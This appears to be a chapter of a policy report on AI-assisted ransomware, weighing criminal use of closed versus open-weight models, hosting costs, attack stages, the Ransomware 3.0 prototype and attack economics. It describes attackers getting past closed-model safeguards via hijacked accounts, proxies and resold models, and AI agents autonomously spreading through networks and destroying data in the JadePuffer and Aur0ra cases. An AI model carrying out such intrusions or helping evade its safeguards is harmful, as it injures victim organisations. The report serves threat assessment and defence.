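The best evidence for this view comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company that studied four previously unreported hacking groups active between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models, and all four got past the safeguards. WIRED reported the findings in October, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises them.

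One group, working in Spanish and English, attacked Argentine health care bodies and broke into at least 15 organisations. It used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one AI agent directing each attack and another carrying it out. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, relying mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which it reached through a proxy service in China. The other two, a Russian-speaking group apparently after money and an Indonesian-speaking group, had less skill and simpler software but still broke into several targets.

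Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that the attackers used no new exploits. They went after common, preventable weaknesses, but faster and in greater numbers than people could have alone. Humans still chose the targets and started the attacks. If AI-assisted crime looks like this, criminals can commit it with closed models and have no pressing need for open ones.

Other researchers found the same preference. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in Talos's records used mostly closed models, and that some seemed to be using AI accounts hijacked from businesses. A hacker with a stolen account pays nothing for the model, and the developer's records point first to the account's owner. ThreatDown examined the AI services that criminals sell to each other and found that most were either frauds or mainstream models resold at a markup or with their safeguards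 bypassed. Models built by criminals were extremely rare. This fits Aaron Walton's point to Axios about the skill and hardware that open models need.

### How far to trust the evidence on preferences

All this evidence comes from attackers whom somebody observed. Talos's records include histories left by coding programs that mostly run closed models, so its sample was likely to contain many closed-model users. Anthropic can report on people who misuse Claude, but nobody can do the same for people who run DeepSeek's models in private. The share of attackers using open models is therefore probably higher than these studies suggest.

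This objection applies less to CrowdStrike's study. All four groups had left their AI infrastructure exposed on the web, so the researchers could see which models they used, open or closed, and Claude still came first. But the study covered only four groups, all of them careless. A gang that makes the effort to run its own model might also secure its servers, and a study like this would miss it.

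State-linked spies seem to have moved further towards open models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. DeepSeek's models were popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise. However, TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and the rise in attacks may have causes other than AI.

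In October CrowdStrike caught another China-linked group, Vapor Panda, using a DeepSeek model in a campaign against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's November 2026 article on the campaign describes attempted break-ins in at least 14 countries within 11 days, all run from a single control server. The attackers also used a second commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's October 2026 account. These groups wanted secrets rather than ransoms, so their choices are only a rough guide to what ransomware gangs will do.

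In CrowdStrike's study, the four groups nearly always used older models rather than the latest ones, partly, Meyers suggested, to save money. This weakens the case that open weights add little, because the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones hardly matter to criminals who are content with older models. The group that attacked Argentine health care, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5, and by July AISI had tested open-weight models that performed about as well. That group could probably have done the same work with open models alone.

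Attackers therefore seem to have preferred closed models in mid-2026 mostly for convenience. Closed models were easy to get and worked well with the available agent software, and their safeguards were not much of an obstacle. If developers made those safeguards harder to get past, many of these attackers would have a good substitute in open-weight models.

### What it takes to run a model of three trillion parameters

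The lasting part of the objection is about hardware. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its model of the same name, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. Only 104 billion of them, less than 4%, are active for any one token. Most of the parameters are in 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses 16 of these for each token. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but saves very little memory, because the next token may need a different 16, and fetching them from an ordinary disk would be far too slow.

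The chipmaker AMD says the weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per parameter. They have to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run large AI models. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone takes 20 of them (1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5). The text that the model is working on needs additional memory.

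Kimi K3 is free to obtain, but according to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for running it as a full-scale service. The Chinese technology column *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔"承担不起"的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) estimates that the accelerators alone would cost a business more than 17 million yuan, roughly $2.4 million. They would draw about 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can provide.

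A gang can rent the hardware to run the model, and it does not need enough to serve thousands of customers. AMD got the model running on eight of its own high-memory accelerators. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day and $46,000 a month, and the model was ready for use eleven minutes after the software started. These results come from companies advertising their products, and a criminal would still need the skill to set the system up and a way to pay without being identified. Even so, $1,500 a day is not much to a gang that demands hundreds of thousands of dollars from each victim.

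An easier route is to use a hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and charges customers for each token, much as a closed developer does. *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese news agency 财联社, lists Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks among the infrastructure companies that supported Kimi K3 from the first day. Moonshot itself charged $15 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of comparable closed models. Price matters to attackers. CrowdStrike concluded that token budgets limit AI-run campaigns more than engineering complexity does, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026).

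At a host's price of $15 per million output tokens, $64 buys about 4.3 million. An attacker who rents machines for $64 an hour therefore saves money only by generating more than that every hour, which would take many agents working at once. The threshold is lower in practice because hosts also charge for the text a model reads, and agents read a lot. For a smaller operation, the main reason to rent machines is privacy.

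A host can see its customers' requests, keep records of them and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it also knows which models it is running, so it could work with their developers to watch for misuse, unlike a general cloud company that only rents out machines. The choices look like this:

| How the attacker uses the model | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access | Can the attacker remove refusals? |
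| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model, from its developer | The developer | The developer | No |
| Open model, through a hosting company | The host | The host, but others offer the same model | Usually not |
| Open model, on rented machines | Normally nobody else | The cloud company, if it notices | Yes |
| Open model, on the attacker's own machines | Nobody else | Nobody, unless police seize the machines | Yes |

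Hosting removes much of the hardware problem but brings back much of the monitoring. An attacker who wants both low cost and privacy has to accept a smaller, weaker model. A ban hurts less than it would with a closed model, because the attacker can open an account with another host and keep using the same model. How well hosts monitor their customers therefore matters a good deal, and whether the law should require them to do so is a question for the rules on release.

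Hardware is no obstacle for another kind of crime. Many open-weight image generators run on an ordinary laptop, and modified versions of them have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Bengio and colleagues. Those offenders also had a strong reason to avoid closed services. Ransomware gangs have a weaker reason, as long as closed safeguards are easy to get past, and a much larger hardware bill. But those safeguards could improve, and the hardware bill could fall.

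### Who gains most

Established ransomware groups with money and technical staff stand to gain the most from open weights. They attack all year round, so losing a closed-model account mid-campaign would disrupt them more than it would an occasional hacker, and they have more to fear from records that police could obtain. They can also spread the cost of machines and setup over many victims, and train a model on their own past attacks. State-linked groups gain for similar reasons, particularly those in countries where American companies do not offer their models.

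Sellers of criminal AI services could gain nearly as much. Most now depend on closed developers who can cut them off, whereas nobody could withdraw an open model. ThreatDown mentions one service that costs $50 a week. At that price, about 215 subscribers would cover the $46,000 a month that Hyperstack charges for 32 accelerators, although that many people running agents at once would probably need more machines. ThreatDown thinks criminal markets could be offering models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026.

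Skilled hackers who work alone gain less from open weights for now. They can use a better closed model for free through a hijacked business account, and if they lose that account they can look for another. Open weights are mostly a fallback for them, but would become more valuable if closed developers got better at spotting stolen accounts.

Novices gain least from open weights, partly because they can't run a model of this size themselves, and a hosting company can watch them much as a closed developer can. Talos found that unskilled hackers used AI to make tools that worked but were poor, and could not improve them, while experts built far more powerful ones. Removing a model's refusals does not teach novices what to ask for or how to judge the answer. They are more likely to benefit indirectly, by buying from someone who has done the difficult part, or later, when open models can run an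 attack with very little direction.

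## Which stages of a ransomware operation AI speeds up

A model helps a criminal most with work that person cannot do, or cannot do quickly. A ransomware operation has roughly six stages: choosing victims, getting in, spreading through the network, finding and stealing valuable data, locking systems, and negotiating. Criminals can already buy access and rent the locking software, so AI saves them little at those two stages. By late 2026, AI had made the biggest difference in spreading through the network, which had usually required an experienced human intruder.

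### Choosing victims and getting in

Gangs mostly choose victims from among the networks they can already enter. To choose, they need to find out what each company does, how much it earns and how long it could afford to stay shut. SentinelLABS found criminals using language models for this much as sales teams do, to pick promising targets out of large collections of leaked data. A model can do the research quickly and in any language. But gangs would most like to know whether a company will pay, and that information is rarely written down.

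An attacker gets in through a stolen password, an unpatched flaw or an employee who falls for a trick. AI models help most clearly with tricking employees. Bengio and colleagues judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the rise between 2024 and 2025 in phishing (fraudulent messages that get people to hand over passwords or open malicious files). They thought AI had contributed much less to the theft of data and credentials.

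AI began to help with exploits later. In December 2025, SentinelLABS knew of few credible cases in which AI had written an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw. A language model had written one exploit that caused alarm that month, but the exploit did not work. In a later Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits from published fixes, so the SentinelLABS finding is now out of date as a guide to what AI can do.

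Ransomware gangs have less use for this ability than spies do, because they can buy access. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes a gang, Aurora (also spelled Aur0ra), that used an AI agent only after it had credentials or another way in. The security company Sophos, which investigated the same gang, concluded that ordinary precautions such as patching software promptly and using login checks that resist phishing remain effective, as long as defenders also respond quickly.

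### Spreading through the network

After breaking in, an attacker typically controls one ordinary account and needs control of the whole network. To get it, they map the machines, find more passwords, work out what each account can reach, and try something else whenever a step fails. This work is repetitive but requires skill, and it can take an affiliate days.

Early models needed a lot of help with multi-stage attacks. Researchers at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found that general-purpose models could complete them on test networks of dozens of machines if they had a toolkit that turned their plans into exact commands. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. The open-weight models that took over AISI's test networks later in the year had largely overcome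 these problems, at least on undefended networks.

Real attacks show the same change. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that Aur0ra's agents mapped networks, searched for passwords and moved between machines with little human input. They gained high-level control of some networks, and the owners of three of those networks later appeared on the gang's leak site.

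A case investigated by the security company Bitdefender looks more like work shared between a person and an AI model. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an intruder whose retries came 40 to 101 seconds apart, whether the change was a small correction or a complete rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's own machine, so it could not identify the model or confirm how the work was divided.

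Detection is the main remaining limit. Aur0ra's operators had to tell an agent to be less conspicuous, which fits Irregular's finding that models improve more slowly at avoiding detection than at attacking. An affiliate who supervises several agents may also notice too late that one of them has set off an alarm.

### Data, encryption and negotiation

For double extortion, a gang has to find files on the network that the victim would pay to keep private. A gang that cannot read the victim's language may miss them. SentinelLABS gives the example of a Russian speaker who overlooks a file named "Rechnung", not knowing that this is German for "invoice". Language models remove that obstacle, and they are much better than older search tools at recognising sensitive files in languages other than English. The gang still has to copy the files out before anyone notices, and being able to read them does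 not make this easier. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which ten major ransomware families increased the amount of data they stole by 92.7%, but they judge that AI played only a limited part in such trends.

To lock a victim's systems, attackers need reliable encryption software and enough control to run it on many machines at once. AI can help write the software, and Infosecurity Magazine reports a 2025 case in which a criminal used Claude to develop, refine and distribute several ransomware variants. This helps an affiliate little, because the ransomware group already supplies the software. Aur0ra's operators used an AI agent to look for a victim's backup systems but deployed the ransomware themselves. That was probably sensible for them, since locking is the one step a victim is certain to notice, and a failed attempt warns the defenders.

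A ransomware negotiator has to judge what a victim can afford, write fluently in the victim's language and keep up the pressure for days. In mid-2025 a ransomware group called Global advertised a chat system that it claimed analysed a victim's revenue and past behaviour and adjusted its messages to fit. SentinelLABS also describes an extortion campaign from that summer in which the criminal used Claude to suggest the ransom amount and draft the demands. SentinelLABS expected ready-made multilingual negotiating agents to appear within one to two years. Better messages may not bring in much more money, however, because a victim with good backups has little reason to pay for a decryption key, and fluent writing does not make a gang's promise to delete stolen files more believable.

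### The Ransomware 3.0 prototype

In August 2025, researchers at New York University (NYU) combined several of these stages in one experimental program. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack on an infected machine without human help, how well it would choose files and methods, and what traces it would leave for defenders.

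The researchers tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller (a small computer that runs machinery). Each environment had ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files planted in each set. They measured how many of the planted files the model identified, whether it chose a form of attack that suited the machine, and how often it carried out the attack on the files it had chosen.

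| Environment | Usual form of attack | Planted files found: smaller model | Planted files found: larger model | Attack carried out on chosen files: smaller model | Attack carried out on chosen files: larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal computer | Copying files out | 78% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
| Company server | Locking files | 72% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| Industrial controller | Destroying files | 38% | 48% | 93% | 100% |

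Across all three environments, the smaller model found 63% of the planted files and the larger one found 69%. Both did worst on the controller, where the important files were often settings that the machinery needed and their names did not suggest anything private. Both models wrote a coherent ransom note in every run.

The larger model was more capable but often refused to read out the contents of sensitive files. It completed that step in only 10–40% of runs, depending on the environment, compared with 90–100% for the smaller model. A refusal did not end the attack. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the larger model refused this step but still locked nine of the ten planted files, and the only effect was a less personal ransom note.

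On the company server, the smaller model produced encryption that ran in eight cases, but it followed the intended method correctly in only one. The larger model always followed the method correctly. Most of the errors were small enough that an attacker could write a matching decryption program, but in rare cases they could leave the files poorly protected or impossible to recover.

The run on the company server showed few of the bursts of activity that security software often uses to recognise ransomware, partly because the program attacked only a handful of files. Raz and colleagues suggested that defenders watch access to sensitive files instead.

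The program started on a machine that was already infected and stopped at the ransom note, so the paper overstates its scope by calling this the full life cycle of an attack. Raz and colleagues did not test breaking in, gaining higher privileges, spreading to other machines, evading security software or negotiating. The prototype showed that open models of 2025 could do the parts of the job that criminals already found easy, but not whether they could do the harder parts.

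### How PromptLock was mistaken for criminal malware

The prototype became widely known as PromptLock after the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced on 27 August 2025 that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware". ESET's researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the NYU team had uploaded it during final testing, and ESET knew nothing about its origin except that the upload came from the United States.

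ESET's first announcement called PromptLock a proof of concept, and its researchers had not seen it in any real attack. But much of the coverage presented it as a discovery "in the wild", the security industry's phrase for malware in actual use. After the NYU team got in touch, ESET added a note about the academic project to its findings on 3 September. ESET still describes PromptLock as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if the phrase covers laboratory work.

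Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the mix-up had been "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about defences. The mix-up also added a false data point to the debate about criminal adoption. A file on a scanning site proves that somebody wrote a program, but if the program is unfinished and has no known victims, the file is weak evidence of criminal use.

### The SentinelLABS assessment a year later

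In a December 2025 assessment, SentinelLABS described three changes in the ransomware trade: newcomers were finding it easier to enter, small and short-lived crews were replacing the big gangs, and state hackers and criminals were becoming harder to tell apart. These changes began before language models were widely available, but the analysts thought models were speeding them up. They had not seen AI produce a new kind of attack. They warned that researchers knew very little about how criminals used models, since most of the evidence came from AI companies' reports and the rest from the occasional victim who found traces of a model's work. With so few cases, it was easy to overestimate how much AI was changing ransomware.

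The assessment's view of techniques has held up well. Baciu found nothing new in the tools used against the schools, and CrowdStrike said much the same of the four groups it studied in 2026. The number of active ransomware brands has kept growing, which fits the assessment, but that growth alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

SentinelLABS also expected top gangs to move to models they ran themselves, but there is still little evidence that they have. Aur0ra's operators began almost entirely with Anthropic's models and later added others, including Moonshot's, but they worked through a commercial coding assistant. The forecasts covered the next one to two years, so this one could still come true.

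In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. In July, the security company Sysdig reported one, which it named JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and executed with no human directing it. *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (The News International, 2026) reports that the agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data. This is a single case from a company that sells security products, but Aur0ra and the school attack provide similar evidence.

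SentinelLABS judged whether AI had transformed ransomware mainly by looking for new tactics, and there still seem to be none. But an agent that does a day of a skilled affiliate's work adds to the labour available for attacks, even if every step is already known. SentinelLABS noticed an early sign of this in the 2025 extortion campaign, which needed far fewer people than a gang would normally have used. Its assessment can therefore be right about techniques and still be too reassuring about the number of attacks.

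### More attacks, more attackers and more damage

A wave could come from more attacks per criminal, more people able to attack, or more damage per attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a similar division in nine models of AI-assisted attacks, two of them about ransomware. They estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack as

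number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

Because the four factors multiply, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in harm. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the harm would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

How many attacks one criminal can carry out depends mostly on the stage that takes the most skilled time, which is usually spreading through the victim's network. Suppose an affiliate spends 40 hours on an attack, 24 of them on spreading. If agents cut those 24 hours to four, the affiliate could attack twice as often. Saving two hours on writing and translating the demands would allow only about 5% more attacks. Even if spreading took no time, the other 16 hours would limit the affiliate to two and a half times as many attacks until AI sped up those stages too.

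Attackers may be limited by more than time. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models. According to the explanations behind the estimates, criminals who attack more often run a greater risk of being caught and need more infrastructure.

The number of people able to carry out an attack depends on the stage at which newcomers fail. Murray and colleagues treat every stage as necessary, so they multiply the chances of success at each one. Suppose a newcomer who has bought access and rented software has a 5% chance of spreading through the victim's network and a 90% chance of getting through each of the five other stages. The whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.05). An agent that raised the chance of spreading to 50% would raise the total to about 30%, while perfecting any one of the other stages would raise it only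 to 3.3%. For an expert who already succeeds at spreading 90% of the time, an agent would do little to raise the chance of success and would mainly save time.

In the two ransomware models, AI brought in more attackers against small firms and greatly increased the number of successful attacks on them, but it made much less difference for large firms. This matches what the test ranges suggest about poorly defended networks, but Murray and colleagues rightly call their numbers illustrative. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Nine human experts who also assessed the small-firm model expected a much larger increase in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues also assumed that defenders do not adapt, and they modeled the AI of October 2025. In the ransomware models, AI helps more with getting in and causing the final damage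 than with spreading, whereas Aur0ra's operators handled the break-in and the deployment themselves and gave the agents the work in between.

Damage per attack depends more on the remaining stages. A gang does more harm if it picks victims that cannot tolerate downtime, finds their most sensitive files, reaches their backups and bargains well. There is less published evidence that AI has raised this damage than there is for the other two effects. In Murray and colleagues' model of attacks on large firms, expected harm fell with the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts thought the tools would hinder a gang in setting the ransom, and part of the fall came from how the experts expressed their uncertainty.

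AI could also make attacks more damaging without making them more profitable. Faulty encryption of the kind the smaller model wrote for Ransomware 3.0 can make files unrecoverable, and the agent in the JadePuffer case destroyed data. Victims of such attacks lose their files whether or not they pay, and a gang known for this will find it harder to get victims to pay.

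## How cheaper attacks change the economics of ransomware

A ransomware gang has reason to attack more often only if the extra attacks make money. When an attempt costs less, smaller ransoms become profitable, so cheap AI attacks especially threaten small organisations. But computing is already one of the smaller costs of an AI-run attack, and companies that negotiate for victims report that most of their clients now refuse to pay.

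### Expected profit per attempt

An attacker's expected profit from one attempt is

*s* × *q* × *k* × *R* − *c*

where *s* is the chance of a successful break-in, *q* is the chance that the victim then pays, *k* is the share of the ransom that the attacker keeps, *R* is the ransom and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The attacker bears the cost every time but collects only when the break-in succeeds and the victim pays. The attacker breaks even when *R* = *c* / (*s* × *q* × *k*).

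Suppose, for illustration, that *s* = 0.1, *q* = 0.25 and *k* = 0.7. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed and 25 victims pay. If each attempt costs $2,000, the attacker needs an average ransom of about $114,000 to break even. If each attempt costs $50, the break-even ransom is about $2,900.

| Ransom | Expected profit if an attempt costs $2,000 | Expected profit if an attempt costs $50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
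| $5,000 | −$1,913 | $38 |
| $20,000 | −$1,650 | $300 |
| $60,000 | −$950 | $1,000 |
| $400,000 | $5,000 | $6,950 |

The attacker saves $1,950 in every row. That raises the attacker's profit by 39% when the victim might pay $400,000, while an attack on a victim who might pay $20,000 is only worth making with the saving.

Cheaper attempts also let a gang cover its costs when far fewer victims pay. With a ransom of $60,000, a gang that spends $2,000 per attempt needs about 48% of successfully attacked victims to pay, while one that spends $50 needs just over 1%.

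### Why small organisations are more exposed

Many small organisations used to be safe because attacking them took too much of a skilled person's time. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company GuidePoint thinks AI agents are eroding this protection and expects more frequent losses at small and obscure organisations. In one campaign that GuidePoint cites, an attacker used hundreds of agents against print-management servers and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds, a speed at which the attacker doesn't need to decide whether any one victim is worth the effort.

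Smaller victims may also be easier to break into and more willing to pay. In Sophos's *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 34% of organisations with 100–250 employees stopped an attack before the criminals locked data or made a demand, compared with 46% of those with 3,001–5,000. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the group Akira attacked mid-sized companies in bulk. Akira demanded less than gangs that target large companies, but an above-average share of its victims paid. Coveware sees both the demands and the outcomes because it negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims. Local councils look like especially attractive targets, since 72% of the state and local government bodies in Sophos's survey paid, the highest share of any sector.

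A ransomware attack that earns a criminal a few thousand dollars could cost even a small victim, such as a dental practice, many times as much. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident. The smallest organisations in its data have 100 employees, so the figure would be lower for a dental practice.

### Why lower costs do not by themselves predict a wave

The model shows which attempts would be profitable, but not how many a gang can make. In the table, 1,000 attempts at $5,000 ransoms earn the attacker $37,500 and require negotiating with 25 paying victims. Six attempts at $400,000 ransoms earn more than that on average. A gang with a limited number of negotiators would go after larger victims first and turn to small ones only when it ran out of better targets or its agents had time to spare.

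The chances of success and payment will also change as gangs attack more networks, because some of the additional networks will be harder to enter and some will have owners with little money. If many gangs cut their costs at once, they will compete for the same victims. The fall in cost from $2,000 to $50 could therefore lead to anything from a small increase in attacks to a large one.

Evidence that gangs are moving towards smaller victims is mixed. Corsin Camichel, who founded the ransomware tracker eCrime.ch, sees fewer large break-ins and more attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because criminals assume that these pay faster. But Coveware reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the median victim among its clients in the second quarter of 2026 had 750 employees, 50% more than in the previous quarter, and that only 18.2% of cases involved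 organisations with 11–100 employees. Very small firms rarely hire professional negotiators such as Coveware, so the company would be slow to notice a surge of attacks on them.

### What AISI's test runs cost

AISI published the costs of its July 2026 tests, calculated at the developers' advertised prices. A full-length run on a cyber range used 100 million tokens. For the short tasks, AISI compared each open model with a closed model of similar ability, using only tasks that both solved every time, so those costs are comparable only within each pair.

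| Comparison | Model | Full-length range run | Average short task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| First pair | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Second pair | Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| Second pair | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The lower price would help only if V4-Pro could complete the attack, and it had done poorly on long attacks. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its bills may have differed from these figures.

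In the December tests, each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Martin reports that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker also has to pay for failed runs. If those cost about the same, ten attempts cost about $420. That is about $140 per success on the easier Doing Life range, where three of ten attempts succeeded, and about $420 on the harder version, where one did.

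Human labour costs far more. At an assumed wage of $50–100 an hour, the roughly 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones, AISI's older cyber range, would cost $1,000–2,000. The illustrative fall from $2,000 to $50 is therefore a reasonable guess for the cost of moving through a simple network, but not for the whole attack.

### Why a $42 run is not a $42 attack

An attacker first needs access to a victim's network, which can be bought. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that the average price of this access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, based on data from the cybercrime prevention company Darkweb IQ. Even the lower price is ten times the cost of the Kimi run.

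If a gang spends $439 on access and $42 on computing, each attempt costs $481, which raises the break-even ransom in the example to about $27,500. Free computing would lower it only to about $25,100. But a gang that buys access should succeed more often than one time in ten. With a success rate of 30%, the break-even ransom is about $9,200. Gangs that find their own way in can spend less, but more of their attempts will fail.

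The fall in access prices would by itself cut the break-even ransom in the example by about $56,000, and it happened before any open-weight model had taken over one of AISI's ranges. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen logins. AI had therefore probably begun to make ransomware cheaper before it could carry out the attacks, but nobody has measured how much of the fall it caused. The cheap offers are often of limited use, and proven access with high privileges still sells for more.

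An agent is also more likely to fail on a real network than on a test network, because a real one has no planted route to find and may have people defending it. If the agent sets off an alarm, the gang can lose access that it has paid for.

Spending more on computing raises an attacker's success rate, but with diminishing returns. AISI found in its work on token budgets that each doubling of the tokens per attempt adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose each doubling adds five points. Raising success from 10% to 30% then takes four doublings, so a $10 run becomes a $160 run. If computing is the only cost, the attacker does better by making many cheap attempts on different networks, because the longer run costs sixteen times as much and succeeds only three times as often. If the attacker also pays $439 for access to each network, the longer run is worth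 it, because less of that access is wasted and the break-even ransom falls by more than half. The spread of cheap agents could therefore produce both quick, crude attacks on anyone exposed and persistent attacks on networks where the gang has paid for entry.

The market for software flaws shows a similar gap between the cost of running a model and the value of what it produces. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates the cost of generating a possible flaw from the costs of confirming it and proving that an attacker could use it. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 flaws for $1 each, and only ten are usable. The computing cost is $100 per usable flaw. But if a specialist spends $100 checking each suggestion, the total cost per usable flaw rises to $10,100. In 2024 one broker offered $5–7 million for ways of breaking into an iPhone that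 were unknown to Apple, because buyers wanted something reliable, exclusive and hard to detect.

Pesoli and colleagues also point out that attackers choose the cheapest of several ways into a network, so cheaper exploits don't save money for a gang that already gets in with stolen logins.

### Total payments

The broadest estimate of ransom income comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Chainalysis gathers criminals' wallet addresses from sources such as ransom notes and dark web posts. It then follows payments to those addresses on the blockchain, the public record of transactions. This method captures payments that victims never disclose, but misses those sent to addresses nobody has linked to ransomware.

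Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025, 8% less than the $892 million it now estimates for 2024. Payments were probably about flat, though, because Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to eventually approach or exceed $900 million. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which it raised as it identified more wallets.

Attacks claimed on leak sites rose by 50% in the same year, so payments per claimed attack fell by about 39%, or by a third if total payments reach $900 million. Some of the claims were old or false, which exaggerates the fall. Even so, gangs seem to have been earning clearly less per attack before the open-weight releases of 2026. Falling costs could explain why they kept attacking, but so could desperation to make up lost income, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

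The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) summarises figures that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, compiled from American bank reports. Ransomware payments fell by a third from 2023 to $734 million in 2024, although the number of incidents hardly changed. The 2024 total is in the same range as Chainalysis's, which gives some reassurance about both estimates because their methods are so different.

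### How many victims pay, and how much

Estimates of the share of victims who pay range from about 20% to more than half:

| Source of the figure | Period | Share who paid | How the figure was collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coveware | Third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% | Incidents it helped victims handle |
| GuidePoint, reported by Hinton | Third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% | 29 negotiations for clients |
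| Chainalysis | 2025 | 28% | Traced payments, alongside leak-site claims |
| Sophos | 2026 report | 48% | Survey of victims whose data was encrypted |

The Coveware figure comes from *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026), which describes payment rates as close to historic lows. In the previous quarter, only 15% of Coveware clients threatened over stolen data alone had paid. GuidePoint's rate was 50% a year earlier, but its new rate is based on only about six paying clients. The 95% Wilson interval for the new rate is 10% to 38%, which accounts for chance variation but not for GuidePoint seeing mainly severe cases.

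Surveys find higher payment rates than the case records do. Sophos counts only victims whose data the criminals encrypted, who have more reason to pay than victims of data theft alone. But a survey by the security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), and the published summary mentions no such restriction. The gap may exist because victims who hire a negotiator get better advice, or because the surveys reach different kinds of victims. The profit model's illustrative 25% is close to the rate in the case records but well below the survey rates.

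The size of a typical payment is just as uncertain. Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Coveware reports a median of $400,000 and an average of $1,025,278 for the third quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter, its median was lower, at $150,000, but its average was higher, at $1,880,612, because a few victims, many of them law firms, made very large payments. Because so few clients pay, a handful of cases can change these figures substantially.

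Chainalysis's median is probably the better guide to what a small organisation pays, since Coveware's clients can afford a professional negotiator. The average matters more than the median for a gang's total profit, because a few huge payments can cover the cost of many failed attacks. The rise in Chainalysis's median suggests that gangs were not yet collecting many small ransoms in 2025, since those would have lowered it.

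### Cl0p's mass campaigns

Criminals could attack many organisations cheaply well before AI agents. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang Cl0p buys one exploit for a widely used business product, steals data from as many of the product's users as possible, and then tries to extort each of them. The exploit for the first campaign, in 2021, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, or at most a few thousand dollars for each of the more than 100 victims. Coveware estimates that nearly 25% of the victims paid and that Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

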